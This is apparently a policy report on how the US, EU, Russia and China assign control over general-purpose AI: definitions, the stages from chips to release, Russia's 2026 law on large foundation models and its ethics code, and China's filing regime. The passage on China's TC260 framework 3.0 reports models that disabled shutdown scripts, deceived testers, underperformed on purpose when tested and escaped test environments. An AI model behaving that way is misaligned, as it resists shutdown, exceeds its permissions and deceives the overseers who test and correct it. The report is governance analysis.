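# Who Controls General-Purpose AI Under National Rules, and What That Means for International Coordination

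## What it means to control general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that other developers can build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, while people almost everywhere use them. In recent years, governments have written rules on who may build these models, who has to test them and who can take one out of use. Some rules give these decisions to a state body, while others leave most of them to the company. Some proposals would give part of this authority to an international organisation.

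### Terms that change meaning from law to law

Researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that a developer trains on a very large body of data and then adapts to many uses. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), "general-purpose" replaced that term after the EU's AI Act adopted the word. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition: a model that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market.

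Russia has its own definition, in a law on "large foundation models" that its president signed in July 2026, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, lists the tests. The software must aim to perform intellectual tasks at or above human level, suit a large number of such tasks, serve as a base for other software, and have at least one billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that make up a trained model. At two bytes each, a billion of them fill about 2 gigabytes, whereas Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, some 500 times as much. The size test therefore hardly narrows the class, and whether a model qualifies depends mostly on how an official interprets the human-level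 requirement.

"Frontier model" is a relative term for a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The safety commitments of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul use roughly that wording. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists other definitions, some of which add a capacity for severe public harm while others use training compute (the total computation used to train a model), and concludes that no agreed definition exists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no fixed thresholds. Lawmakers would find that harder to do, because companies need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts anything within a year of the state of the art as frontier. It notes that regulators more often choose thresholds of compute, revenue or spending, and that a measure that works now may not work a year later.

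California and the US federal government use different criteria to define frontier models. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The federal category of "covered frontier model" does not depend on compute. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide how much cyber capability brings a model into the category. One model could therefore be a frontier model under California law because of its training compute, a covered frontier model under the federal order because of its cyber capability, and a general-purpose model under EU law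 because of its breadth.

The texts differ mostly because their drafters had different aims. The executive order is about cyber defence, while the Russian law ties its categories to state support for domestic models. Many other texts don't define general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found a definition of general-purpose AI or an equivalent term in 42 of 101 documents, but in only five of the 20 documents that carry binding law.

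Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or future system with human-level ability across most tasks, is an even looser term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and notes that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecasts depend heavily on the definition: in one large survey of experts cited in the RAND paper, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

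The US Congress has used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a statute without defining it. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) mentions the term four times. The lack of a definition does little harm here because the section only tells the Defense Department to set up a committee and study the matter, but a law that imposed a duty once AGI arrived would need a definition that somebody could apply.

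### From chips to release

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, by Barnett's figures, and very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. A government with power over such a firm can count the chips, cap their production or block their export.

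In the next stage, training, the developer uses the chips to process a large amount of data until the model's weights settle. This largely fixes what the model can do, and every product built on it inherits those capabilities. An authority could ask for notice of large training runs, ban runs above a certain size, or require approval before each one starts. It would have to act early, because a finished model is far easier to hide than the data centre that produced it.

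Then the company uses the model itself, often before anyone outside has heard of it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), staff may work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the model may read the company's private code, change experimental code and start new training runs. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has reported that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Regulators normally learn that a product exists through customer complaints, press coverage or independent tests, and internal use produces none of these. An authority can instead demand reports, protect staff who speak up, or place its own people inside the company.

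The rules are unclear about how much internal use they cover. California's law and New York's RAISE Act both cover it, but Kwon and Casper found that neither defines "extensively", a word that part of the duty depends on. In Europe, the AI Act's exception for models in research, development or prototyping suggests that internal use is exempt, while its language about putting a system into service for a company's "own use" suggests that it is covered. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering much internal use, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open.

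A government's options for controlling a model depend on which of two main forms its release takes. With API access, customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can filter requests, keep logs and cut off users, and a government can order it to do any of these. With open weights, the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. A small cluster of chips is enough to run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies, even under government order. The government can then act only against those who misuse the model, or against the platforms and businesses that run it.

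Most existing rules restrict how AI is used. Of the 127 prohibitions Schwab and colleagues counted in their twenty jurisdictions, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A regulator can test for a forbidden capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it.

### Five powers

"Control" can mean at least five things, and a body may hold one of them without the others.

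- To see inside a model. Under Executive Order 14409 a developer can give US agencies access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
- To set conditions. The European Commission lists what the AI Act asks of companies whose models carry systemic risk: they must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.
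- To permit. Russia's government may decide in which sensitive fields, such as state information systems, only models with "sovereign" or "national" status may run.
- To stop. The US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, an episode that appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- To commit the country abroad. Governments that join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI take on obligations towards one another.

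A government's power to stop a model may come from a law that has little to do with AI. In the American case, section 3(c) of the order rules out reading it as authority for any mandatory licence or preclearance, and companies give the government access to their models voluntarily. Yet the same administration made a company withdraw a model. Reading the order alone would therefore lead someone to underestimate the government's power over models.

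### How much force a document has

| Document | Whom it binds | Its usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Those who sign it | Companies can stay out |
| Strategy | At most the government that adopts it | It gives companies no duties |
| Statute | Whomever it names | It may name very few, or start late |
| Executive order | Agencies under the president | A later president can revoke it |
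| Export rule | Anyone who sends listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons | It does not reach purely domestic activity |
| Treaty | States that join | It usually needs national law to reach a company |

A voluntary code's influence depends largely on who signs it. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

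Statutes are binding, but their duties are often narrower than their titles suggest. The Russian law covers large foundation models in general, but Pepeliaev Group notes that its specific security and documentation duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models, and only from March 2027. Bills should be treated separately because they can look stricter than any law in force. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, outside the EU and Korea, every text that would require providers to assess risks is a bill that has not passed.

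Executive Order 14409 instructs officials but creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Agencies must carry it out within existing law and the money Congress provides. Such orders can also be short-lived. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Council of Europe convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, and it covers AI systems in general. Eight of the surveyed jurisdictions negotiated or signed it, but none took on a duty specific to general-purpose models by doing so.

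A document can also have more force in practice than its legal rank suggests. A Japanese interviewee told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Financial supervisors' guidance has a similar effect on banks they already license. None of the five financial documents in the survey creates a statutory duty, but the survey classes 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable, because a bank that ignores one can expect its supervisor to raise the matter at the next inspection.

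### Formal authority and practical control

Formal authority is what a legal text entitles a body to do. Practical control is what that body can bring about with the staff, money and information it has. A state can have formal authority without much practical control. A 2025 US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a company's code, data and model weights, which is about as strong as a power of access can be. But Kwon and Casper observe that officials would already have to know which company to ask, and would have no reason to ask anyone about a model used only internally. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

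A power can also have no effect because it lacks funding. Order 14409 directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it.

Other governments can test AI models but lack the authority to act on the results. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute runs some of the most demanding tests of frontier models anywhere, but it has no statutory mandate. It examines the models that companies choose to submit and cannot make companies change them. Eleven jurisdictions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues have an evaluation body, but only the EU's, the European AI Office, can act on its findings. That count is based on legal mandates, so it shows that the office has formal authority, but not whether it has the people and skills to exercise control in practice.

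Companies, by contrast, hold the weights, run the tests and decide what to disclose, mostly without any law having assigned them these tasks. When the rules do not address an issue, or the body they empower cannot see what the developer is doing, the developer decides by default.

### What the proposed agreements would limit

Proposals for international agreements concentrate on the early stages of a model's life. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that seven call for a registry of where AI chips are, and four would have an authority approve training before it begins. They were studying agreements that rely on controlling hardware, so their sample favours such measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above a set amount of compute, relying on the fact that frontier development needs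 thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives another reason to intervene early, which is that once a dangerous model exists, a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

Even people who favour the approach have doubts about it. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so any fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on monitoring technology that is not yet good enough for governments to rely on. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks countries without a frontier developer should leave development alone and govern how people use the models.

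Interest in the early stages has nonetheless spread to the companies. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported in July that staff of those laboratories, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary.

All such plans first require some control at home. Barnett argues that a state which wants to halt, slow or merely steer AI development with high assurance must be able to monitor training within its own borders, and a government that cannot do so has little proof to offer a foreign partner. In the twenty jurisdictions surveyed, domestic authority mostly starts only at release, rather than covering chips, training or internal use. Fewer than one in three of their provisions on systemic risk apply to a model before release, and some of those are in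 bills rather than enacted law. The survey excludes Russia, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models.

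## Russia: a voluntary code and a law on large models

Two Russian texts deal directly with who controls general-purpose AI. One is an ethics code that the country's leading technology companies adopted in 2021, which includes a sentence placing "general" AI under state control. The other is the law on large foundation models that President Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026. The law is mostly meant to ensure that the models Russian institutions depend on are Russian, rather than to give the code's sentence legal force.

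### What clause 2.9 covers

The code exists in two English versions. *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* refers throughout to Russian legislation, while *AI Ethics Code* uses wording that would suit any country and leaves the name of the administering body blank. In both, clause 2.9 has the heading "Control of the recursive self-improvement" of AI systems. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself and then uses the gain to improve itself further, but the text under the heading doesn't discuss this. It encourages "AI Actors", the code's term for everyone from developers to customers, to cooperate on the question of how universal AI could come about and on preventing the threats it may pose. It adds that the use of such AI "should be under the control of the state".

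The two versions differ in meaning. The Russian-law version refers to "strong" AI and the any-country version to "general" AI, and neither defines its term. For definitions, the Russian-law version points to Russian legislation and strategic planning documents, and the any-country version points to international rules. What developers should cooperate on also differs. In the any-country version, they verify *information* about how people might design a general system, which sounds like monitoring the field. In the Russian-law version, they identify and verify *methods* of creating one, which could almost be read as an invitation to do the research together.

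Neither version names a state body or lists any state powers, such as inspecting a model, licensing it or ordering its withdrawal. State control also applies only to use, so a company could train a general system, test it and store its weights before the state had any role. This may be an oversight, but the drafters did cover earlier stages in clause 2.4, which rules out any AI system capable of purposefully causing harm and expressly includes design and development.

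The code binds only those who join and covers only civil systems, which narrows the clause further. Yet at an April 2026 meeting in the Kremlin, Putin linked AI to national defence and called for Russia to develop and train its foundation models without relying on foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). The code would not apply to a "strong" system that came out of a defence programme.

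Clause 1.5 is the closest the rest of the code comes to outside scrutiny. It encourages developers, "in special cases", to involve a neutral third party or an authorised official body in assessing the risks of critical applications. The assessment must not harm the system's performance or expose trade secrets.

### How the code works in practice

An organisation joins by applying to a commission, which keeps a public register of signatories. The organisation should appoint an ethics officer, preferably on joining and otherwise within two months, and may set up its own ethics commission. Under the Russian-law version, the Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, an industry association, runs the central commission and its secretariat.

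The code's website, *AI Ethics Code*, lists 1,294 signatories. The commission's chairman, Andrey Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, the bank behind the GigaChat models. Other members include people from telecoms companies, universities, the government's Analytical Center and Yandex, which makes the competing YandexGPT. So the state has a say in the commission, but companies that build large models have more influence than they would under an outside supervisor.

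A working group assesses whether signatories comply, but the code contains no penalty and no procedure for expelling anyone. It offers a possible reward instead, as the state or a business partner may take membership into account when granting support. Many signatories probably have little to do with advanced AI, since 423 organisations joined at a single technology congress. The number of signatories therefore indicates how widely the Alliance has promoted the code, but is weak evidence of the code's influence over the few companies able to train a large model.

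### What the 2026 law requires

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed bill 1271570-8 on 8 July 2026, and the official legal portal published the signed law on 26 July, as Interfax reported. The law, now Federal Law 243-FZ, has only 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to the government.

The law covers only large foundation models. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists YandexGPT and GigaChat as Russian examples, and Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as foreign ones. The law does not cover recommendation systems and other narrow tools, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

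Classifying a model as a large foundation model has few consequences by itself. Its provider must tell users who owns the rights to its output and must let them label audio and visual material as AI-made. The more important rules apply to models with one of two special statuses, "sovereign" and "national", which share three conditions.

- **Ownership.** The developer must be a Russian legal entity under the control of the Russian state, a region, a municipality, or a citizen with no other nationality.
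- **Data centres.** The model must answer users' requests, and store data, in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian entities.
- **Values.** The model must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government decides how to check this.

Control means having more than 50 percent of the votes, according to Pepeliaev Group and Denuo. Thotahewage and Tarasenko define it as "50% or more" of the capital, so a joint venture split equally with a foreign partner would qualify. The stricter reading is probably right, because it also appears in a much fuller paraphrase of the law by the law firm Firm.One, *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026). Even under that reading, a foreign partner can hold a large minority stake.

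The data-centre condition goes further than Russia's existing law on personal data, which requires the database to be in Russia but does not restrict who owns the data centre. A company running its model from a foreign-owned data centre in Moscow could therefore comply with that law but not qualify for either status.

The two statuses differ in how much foreign technology they allow. The developer of a sovereign model must carry out every stage itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training and the initial values of the weights. A national model may build on foreign components, including complete foreign models, if they have an open-source licence. The Russian developer must still determine the national model's essential characteristics, such as its structure and adjustable parameters.

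The national category fits how Russian companies already work. Denuo observes that businesses often build on open models such as China's Qwen and DeepSeek. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) argues that nearly all of the country's major AI systems rest on foreign models and that it has almost nothing in the "sovereign" category. If so, a law that recognised only sovereign models would have had very few to support.

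Developers that qualify get priority for state support, access to government data for training, and a copyright exception that lets them train on a protected work if they obtained their copy lawfully or if the work is publicly available without technical barriers. Denuo assumes they will not have to pay for this use.

They must also keep the model secure, write rules for operating it, and maintain technical documentation good enough for a safety assessment. The operating rules must cover how the model is updated and retired, so the developer, not a regulator, writes the terms on which a sovereign model goes out of service. A company that trains a more capable model but never applies for a status has none of these duties.

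### Uses reserved for domestic models

The strongest power in the law lets the government decide in which cases only sovereign or national models are allowed. According to the law's explanatory note, this power is mainly meant for state information systems. Российская газета's *Григоренко* (2026) reported that in June, officials in Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko's office described important critical infrastructure as the first place to use these models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list could be longer.

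Foreign models otherwise remain legal. But under the law on personal data, sending a customer's details to a foreign model can count as a cross-border transfer, which companies must report to Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator.

The law takes effect in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The law enters into force |
| 1 March 2027 | The two statuses, developers' duties, labelling rules and the government's power to reserve uses begin |
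| 1 September 2032 | The exemption for older systems ends |

In December 2026 the law is in force, but no model can yet hold a status under it. The exemption covers information systems that already contain a large model on 1 March 2027, provided they process and store their data in Russia. An agency that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers by that date could apparently keep it for another five and a half years. An agency that uses ChatGPT through an API could not, because its data would leave the country.

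### From the March draft to the final text

The Ministry of Digital Development had started with a far more demanding text. Its consultation on that draft ran from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* (2026). The draft covered the whole AI market and had a third category, "trusted" models. These could be used in the public sector and critical infrastructure only after passing inspection, including by the Federal Security Service (FSB), according to www1.ru's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026). Diplo's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* also lists mandatory testing and certification for security and quality.

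| | March 2026 draft | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Large foundation models |
| Categories | Sovereign, national, trusted | Sovereign, national |
| National models | Wholly Russian, with Russian training data | Foreign open-source components allowed |
| Checks | Testing and certification, with an FSB role for trusted models | Compliance with Russian law and traditional values |
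| AI-made content | Compulsory label | Optional label |
| Liability | Divided among developers, operators, service owners and users | No special rules |
| Planned start | September 2027 | September 2026 |

A May revision still included the trusted category and a special register, www1.ru (2026) reported. It would also have let the government, with the central bank's agreement, require domestic models in banking. By late June the text was down to 13 articles, and its focus had moved from controlling the market to supporting large Russian developers, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

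Denuo links the changes to criticism from the Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, whose experts found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. That criticism explains why the rules on copyright and liability disappeared, but it explains less well why the security inspections did, since they have little to do with civil law.

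The broader March draft may still be in progress. In July, after the Duma had passed the shorter law, Firm.One cited the draft as an example of further federal laws still being worked on.

### The security agencies return

On 27 November 2026 the ministry published draft secondary rules on how a model obtains its status. Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the procedure:

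1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences examines whether the model complies with the law and suits the "cultural context".
2. The developer applies to the ministry, which checks the documents.
3. The ministry sends the application to the security agencies for their agreement.
4. The government commission on digital development makes the decision, on a proposal from its subcommission on AI.
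5. The ministry enters the model in a public register.

These rules are still in public consultation, and the ministry plans to bring them in on 1 March 2027. Коммерсантъ's *Минцифры предложило открыть ИИ доступ к госданным для обучения* (2026) gives the same sequence. Neither report names the agencies, so it is unclear whether the FSB would keep the role the March draft gave it.

If the government adopts the rules as they stand, they will restore much of what parliament left out. If the government reserved state information systems for domestic models, a developer would need the security agencies' agreement to sell a model for those systems, much as it would have needed an inspection under the March draft. But because this requirement would be in government rules, the government could tighten or drop it without going back to parliament.

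The examination also seems poorly suited to detecting the dangers hinted at in clause 2.9. An institute that checks a model against Russian law and traditional values will presumably look at its answers on history, politics or family life. Neither report mentions tests of whether the model can improve itself or help someone break into a power station. The security agencies might ask about such abilities, but the published outline does not describe what they would look for.

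The drafts also add a requirement that a national developer be able to control the model's essential characteristics by itself and be free to train it further, even where this changes what the model does. This seems aimed at companies that put a Russian name on a foreign model they cannot really alter. CNews' *Власти определились, какие ИИ-модели будут считать национальными* (2026) had already judged in August, before these drafts appeared, that far from every AI company would be able to obtain the status.

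### State control or independence from abroad

A decree of February 2026 set up a presidential commission on the development of AI technologies. Its stated purpose is to improve the effectiveness of state policy on creating AI and introducing it into the economy, social services and government, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). The commission's remit thus includes the creation of AI, which clause 2.9 leaves out, but that stated purpose is to advance the technology. Under the November drafts, the government's digital commission, not the presidential one, would decide a model's status.

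The national AI strategy has a similar emphasis. Putin's decree *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), which approved the original strategy, opens with the aim of accelerating AI development. Under the new law, the president still approves the strategy. In November 2026 Putin called for an update looking ahead to 2036, as Luan (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*. He made four requests for domestic models: more digitised data for training, a screen on mobile devices where users can choose a Russian model, conditions that speed up adoption, and wider use of AI in research.

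The 2026 law arguably puts clause 2.9 into practice. A general AI system would almost certainly meet its definition of a large foundation model, since it would do many intellectual tasks at human level or better. From March 2027 the government will be able to decide which models run in sensitive systems, which is a form of state control over use. According to Firm.One's summary, the explanatory note includes the safety of individuals, society and the state among the law's aims.

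That case is weak, because the law depends almost entirely on where a model comes from and hardly at all on how capable or dangerous it is. The government could exclude a harmless foreign model from a ministry's computers while admitting a far more dangerous Russian one. According to Firm.One, the law's definition of AI includes a system's ability to improve its own functions, but none of the three duties on developers specifically addresses self-improvement.

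The law and the code both rely on companies choosing to take part. The code offers possible state support to those that join, and the law turns support into a system of statuses and benefits. A developer that wants neither the benefits nor the reserved markets can stay outside both. According to Firm.One, state support and reserved markets could make participating companies dominant, and the competition authority could then act against them if, for example, they unreasonably refused others access to data.

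When Russian leaders talk about controlling AI, they often mean control by Russia rather than by foreigners. Putin told a conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026 that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, as RT reported in *Путин* (2026). He has also said that Russia must not depend on an external "off switch", according to a headline in Life.ru's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026). The law makes sense as an answer to that worry, because a foreign company or government would find it hard to switch off a model that runs in a Russian-owned data centre under a Russian developer that can retrain it. Clause 2.9 instead concerns the relationship between the Russian state and whoever in Russia builds a general AI system.

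Pending proposals could still change that relationship. A draft amendment to the law on strategic investments, which Firm.One describes, would make developing or using AI a strategic activity, so foreign investors would need approval from a government commission. It too mainly concerns foreign influence. In the November speech, which Luan also summarises, Putin came closer to the concern of clause 2.9 by calling for rules on which operations AI agents may not perform without human control. Such rules would limit what a running system may do, whoever built it, but a Russian company could still create a "strong" AI without asking the state first.

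## China: registration before launch and control of exports

China still has no national law devoted to AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in early November. Its existing rules apply mainly when a company wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public or take the technology abroad. The rules on public services have been in force since 2023, while those on taking technology abroad are mostly a draft from October 2026. Russia's law sorts models by who made them, whereas the Chinese rules depend on who will use a model and whether its technology leaves the country.

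### How a service reaches the Chinese public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other bodies in July 2023. The measures require a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older rules for forums and other online platforms, and officials interpret it broadly, so a general chatbot open to the public will normally qualify.

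The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer assesses its own service. A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer, and at most 5 percent of a separate set that it should.
2. The provincial cyberspace office checks the documents and tries out the model.
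3. The CAC reviews the application at national level.
4. The service gets a filing number, and the CAC publishes its name.

In practice, a provider waits for its number before it launches, so the procedure works much like a licence even though it is called a "filing". The two rounds of review come more from administrative practice than from the Interim Measures, which mention only the security assessment and an algorithm filing under earlier rules. A company whose application stalls therefore has little written procedure to rely on.

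If an app calls someone else's filed model through an API, its operator only has to register with the local cyberspace office. Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals include 133 filings and 224 registrations added in September and October. Only a handful of Chinese companies train frontier models, so most of these services must be more modest. The totals indicate how widely the system covers everyday products, but they are poor evidence of how closely anyone examines the strongest models.

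### What needs no filing

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, use it internally for months and have it write the code for its successor without making a filing. The Chinese text is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, since European lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers a company's own use.

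The rules don't clearly cover publishing a model's weights, because a downloadable file is not obviously a service to the public. Companies that publish weights usually also run a chatbot, which needs a filing. But the filing covers only the company's own service, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

A newer rule applies to research before it starts. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other institutions issued measures on ethics review, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. Universities, institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees that review projects before they proceed. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text removed that qualification. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by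 experts.

This is the closest thing in China's published rules to a check before training. However, the first decision comes from a committee inside the organisation proposing the work, or from a service centre it hires. A service centre may also carry out the expert review if it did not carry out the first review of the same project. How strict the process is will depend on standards for reviewers and risk assessment that two state-backed institutes are still planning.

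### Which body decides what

| Body | Main power over AI models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAC and its local offices | Decide on filings and registrations, inspect providers | In force |
| MIIT | Leads the rules on ethics review | In force |
| Ministry of Commerce | Records exports of listed AI technologies; would license them | Recording in force, licensing in draft |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Sets the export list jointly with the commerce ministry | Draft for the new AI items |
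| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Hosts the office that can block foreign investments; promotes an AI law | Investment review in force, law only announced |
| TC260, a standards committee | Writes safety frameworks and technical standards | Mostly voluntary |

The CAC has the broadest powers. Under the Interim Measures, a provider under inspection must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and must give the inspectors technical help. On paper, this gives the CAC more access than US agencies get under Executive Order 14409, which relies on developers to volunteer. These duties apply only to services the Measures cover, so they do not extend to a model that a company keeps in-house.

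An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave AI its own article in a national statute for the first time. The article commits the state to support research on algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It creates no licence and places no specific duty on developers. In practice, it will probably serve as a legal basis for later AI regulations. Until now, such regulations have had to rely on laws about networks, data and personal information.

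### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

China's most direct official discussion of dangerous AI is in a series of non-binding documents. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The committee works under the CAC's guidance, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

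The first version, available in English as AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), placed loss of control near the end of its list of risks, among the ethical ones. It described a future danger in which an AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) identified growing concern in that version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

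TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says such behaviour has already occurred. It says a model may obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, underperformed on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface says AI development is already accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether people can still foresee and control its speed and direction. Russia's ethics code names recursive self-improvement in a heading but does not discuss it.

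The framework also describes the limits of both forms of release. The company alone designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Users can strip the mechanisms out of an open model, and nobody can send a fix to every copy. But the framework also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

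A company that ignores the framework breaks no law. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can hold up against a company. TC260's advice has become firmer before. The standard developers now use for security assessments began in 2024 as a TC260 technical document, which companies had to take seriously because reviewers used it to judge filings.

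The passages on loss of control could follow the same path. According to Concordia AI, TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are everyday ones, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

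### The law that China has announced

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, the state's main economic planning agency, told a press conference that China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. The agency also wants safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, regular reviews of whether existing rules still fit, and "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision. According to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, officials will encourage developers and operators to disclose safety risks and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative, which matters especially for frontier models.

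Wang gave no draft or date. The justice minister had already promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation, and legal scholars have written several quite different model laws. A group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page statement of principles that would leave the detail to later regulations, while two earlier academic drafts run to about 30 pages each. However, two articles in state media in April argued that conditions were not ripe for a unified law and that a systematic one would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology, according to Concordia AI. The word "basic" in the November announcement may mean that the law will be closer to the Nanjing model, but this is a guess from that word alone.

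### What the draft export controls restrict

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it controls. One part lists technologies that nobody may export, and a longer part lists those whose export is restricted, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that by July 2026 the commerce ministry was consulting large AI and chip companies about adding to the catalogue.

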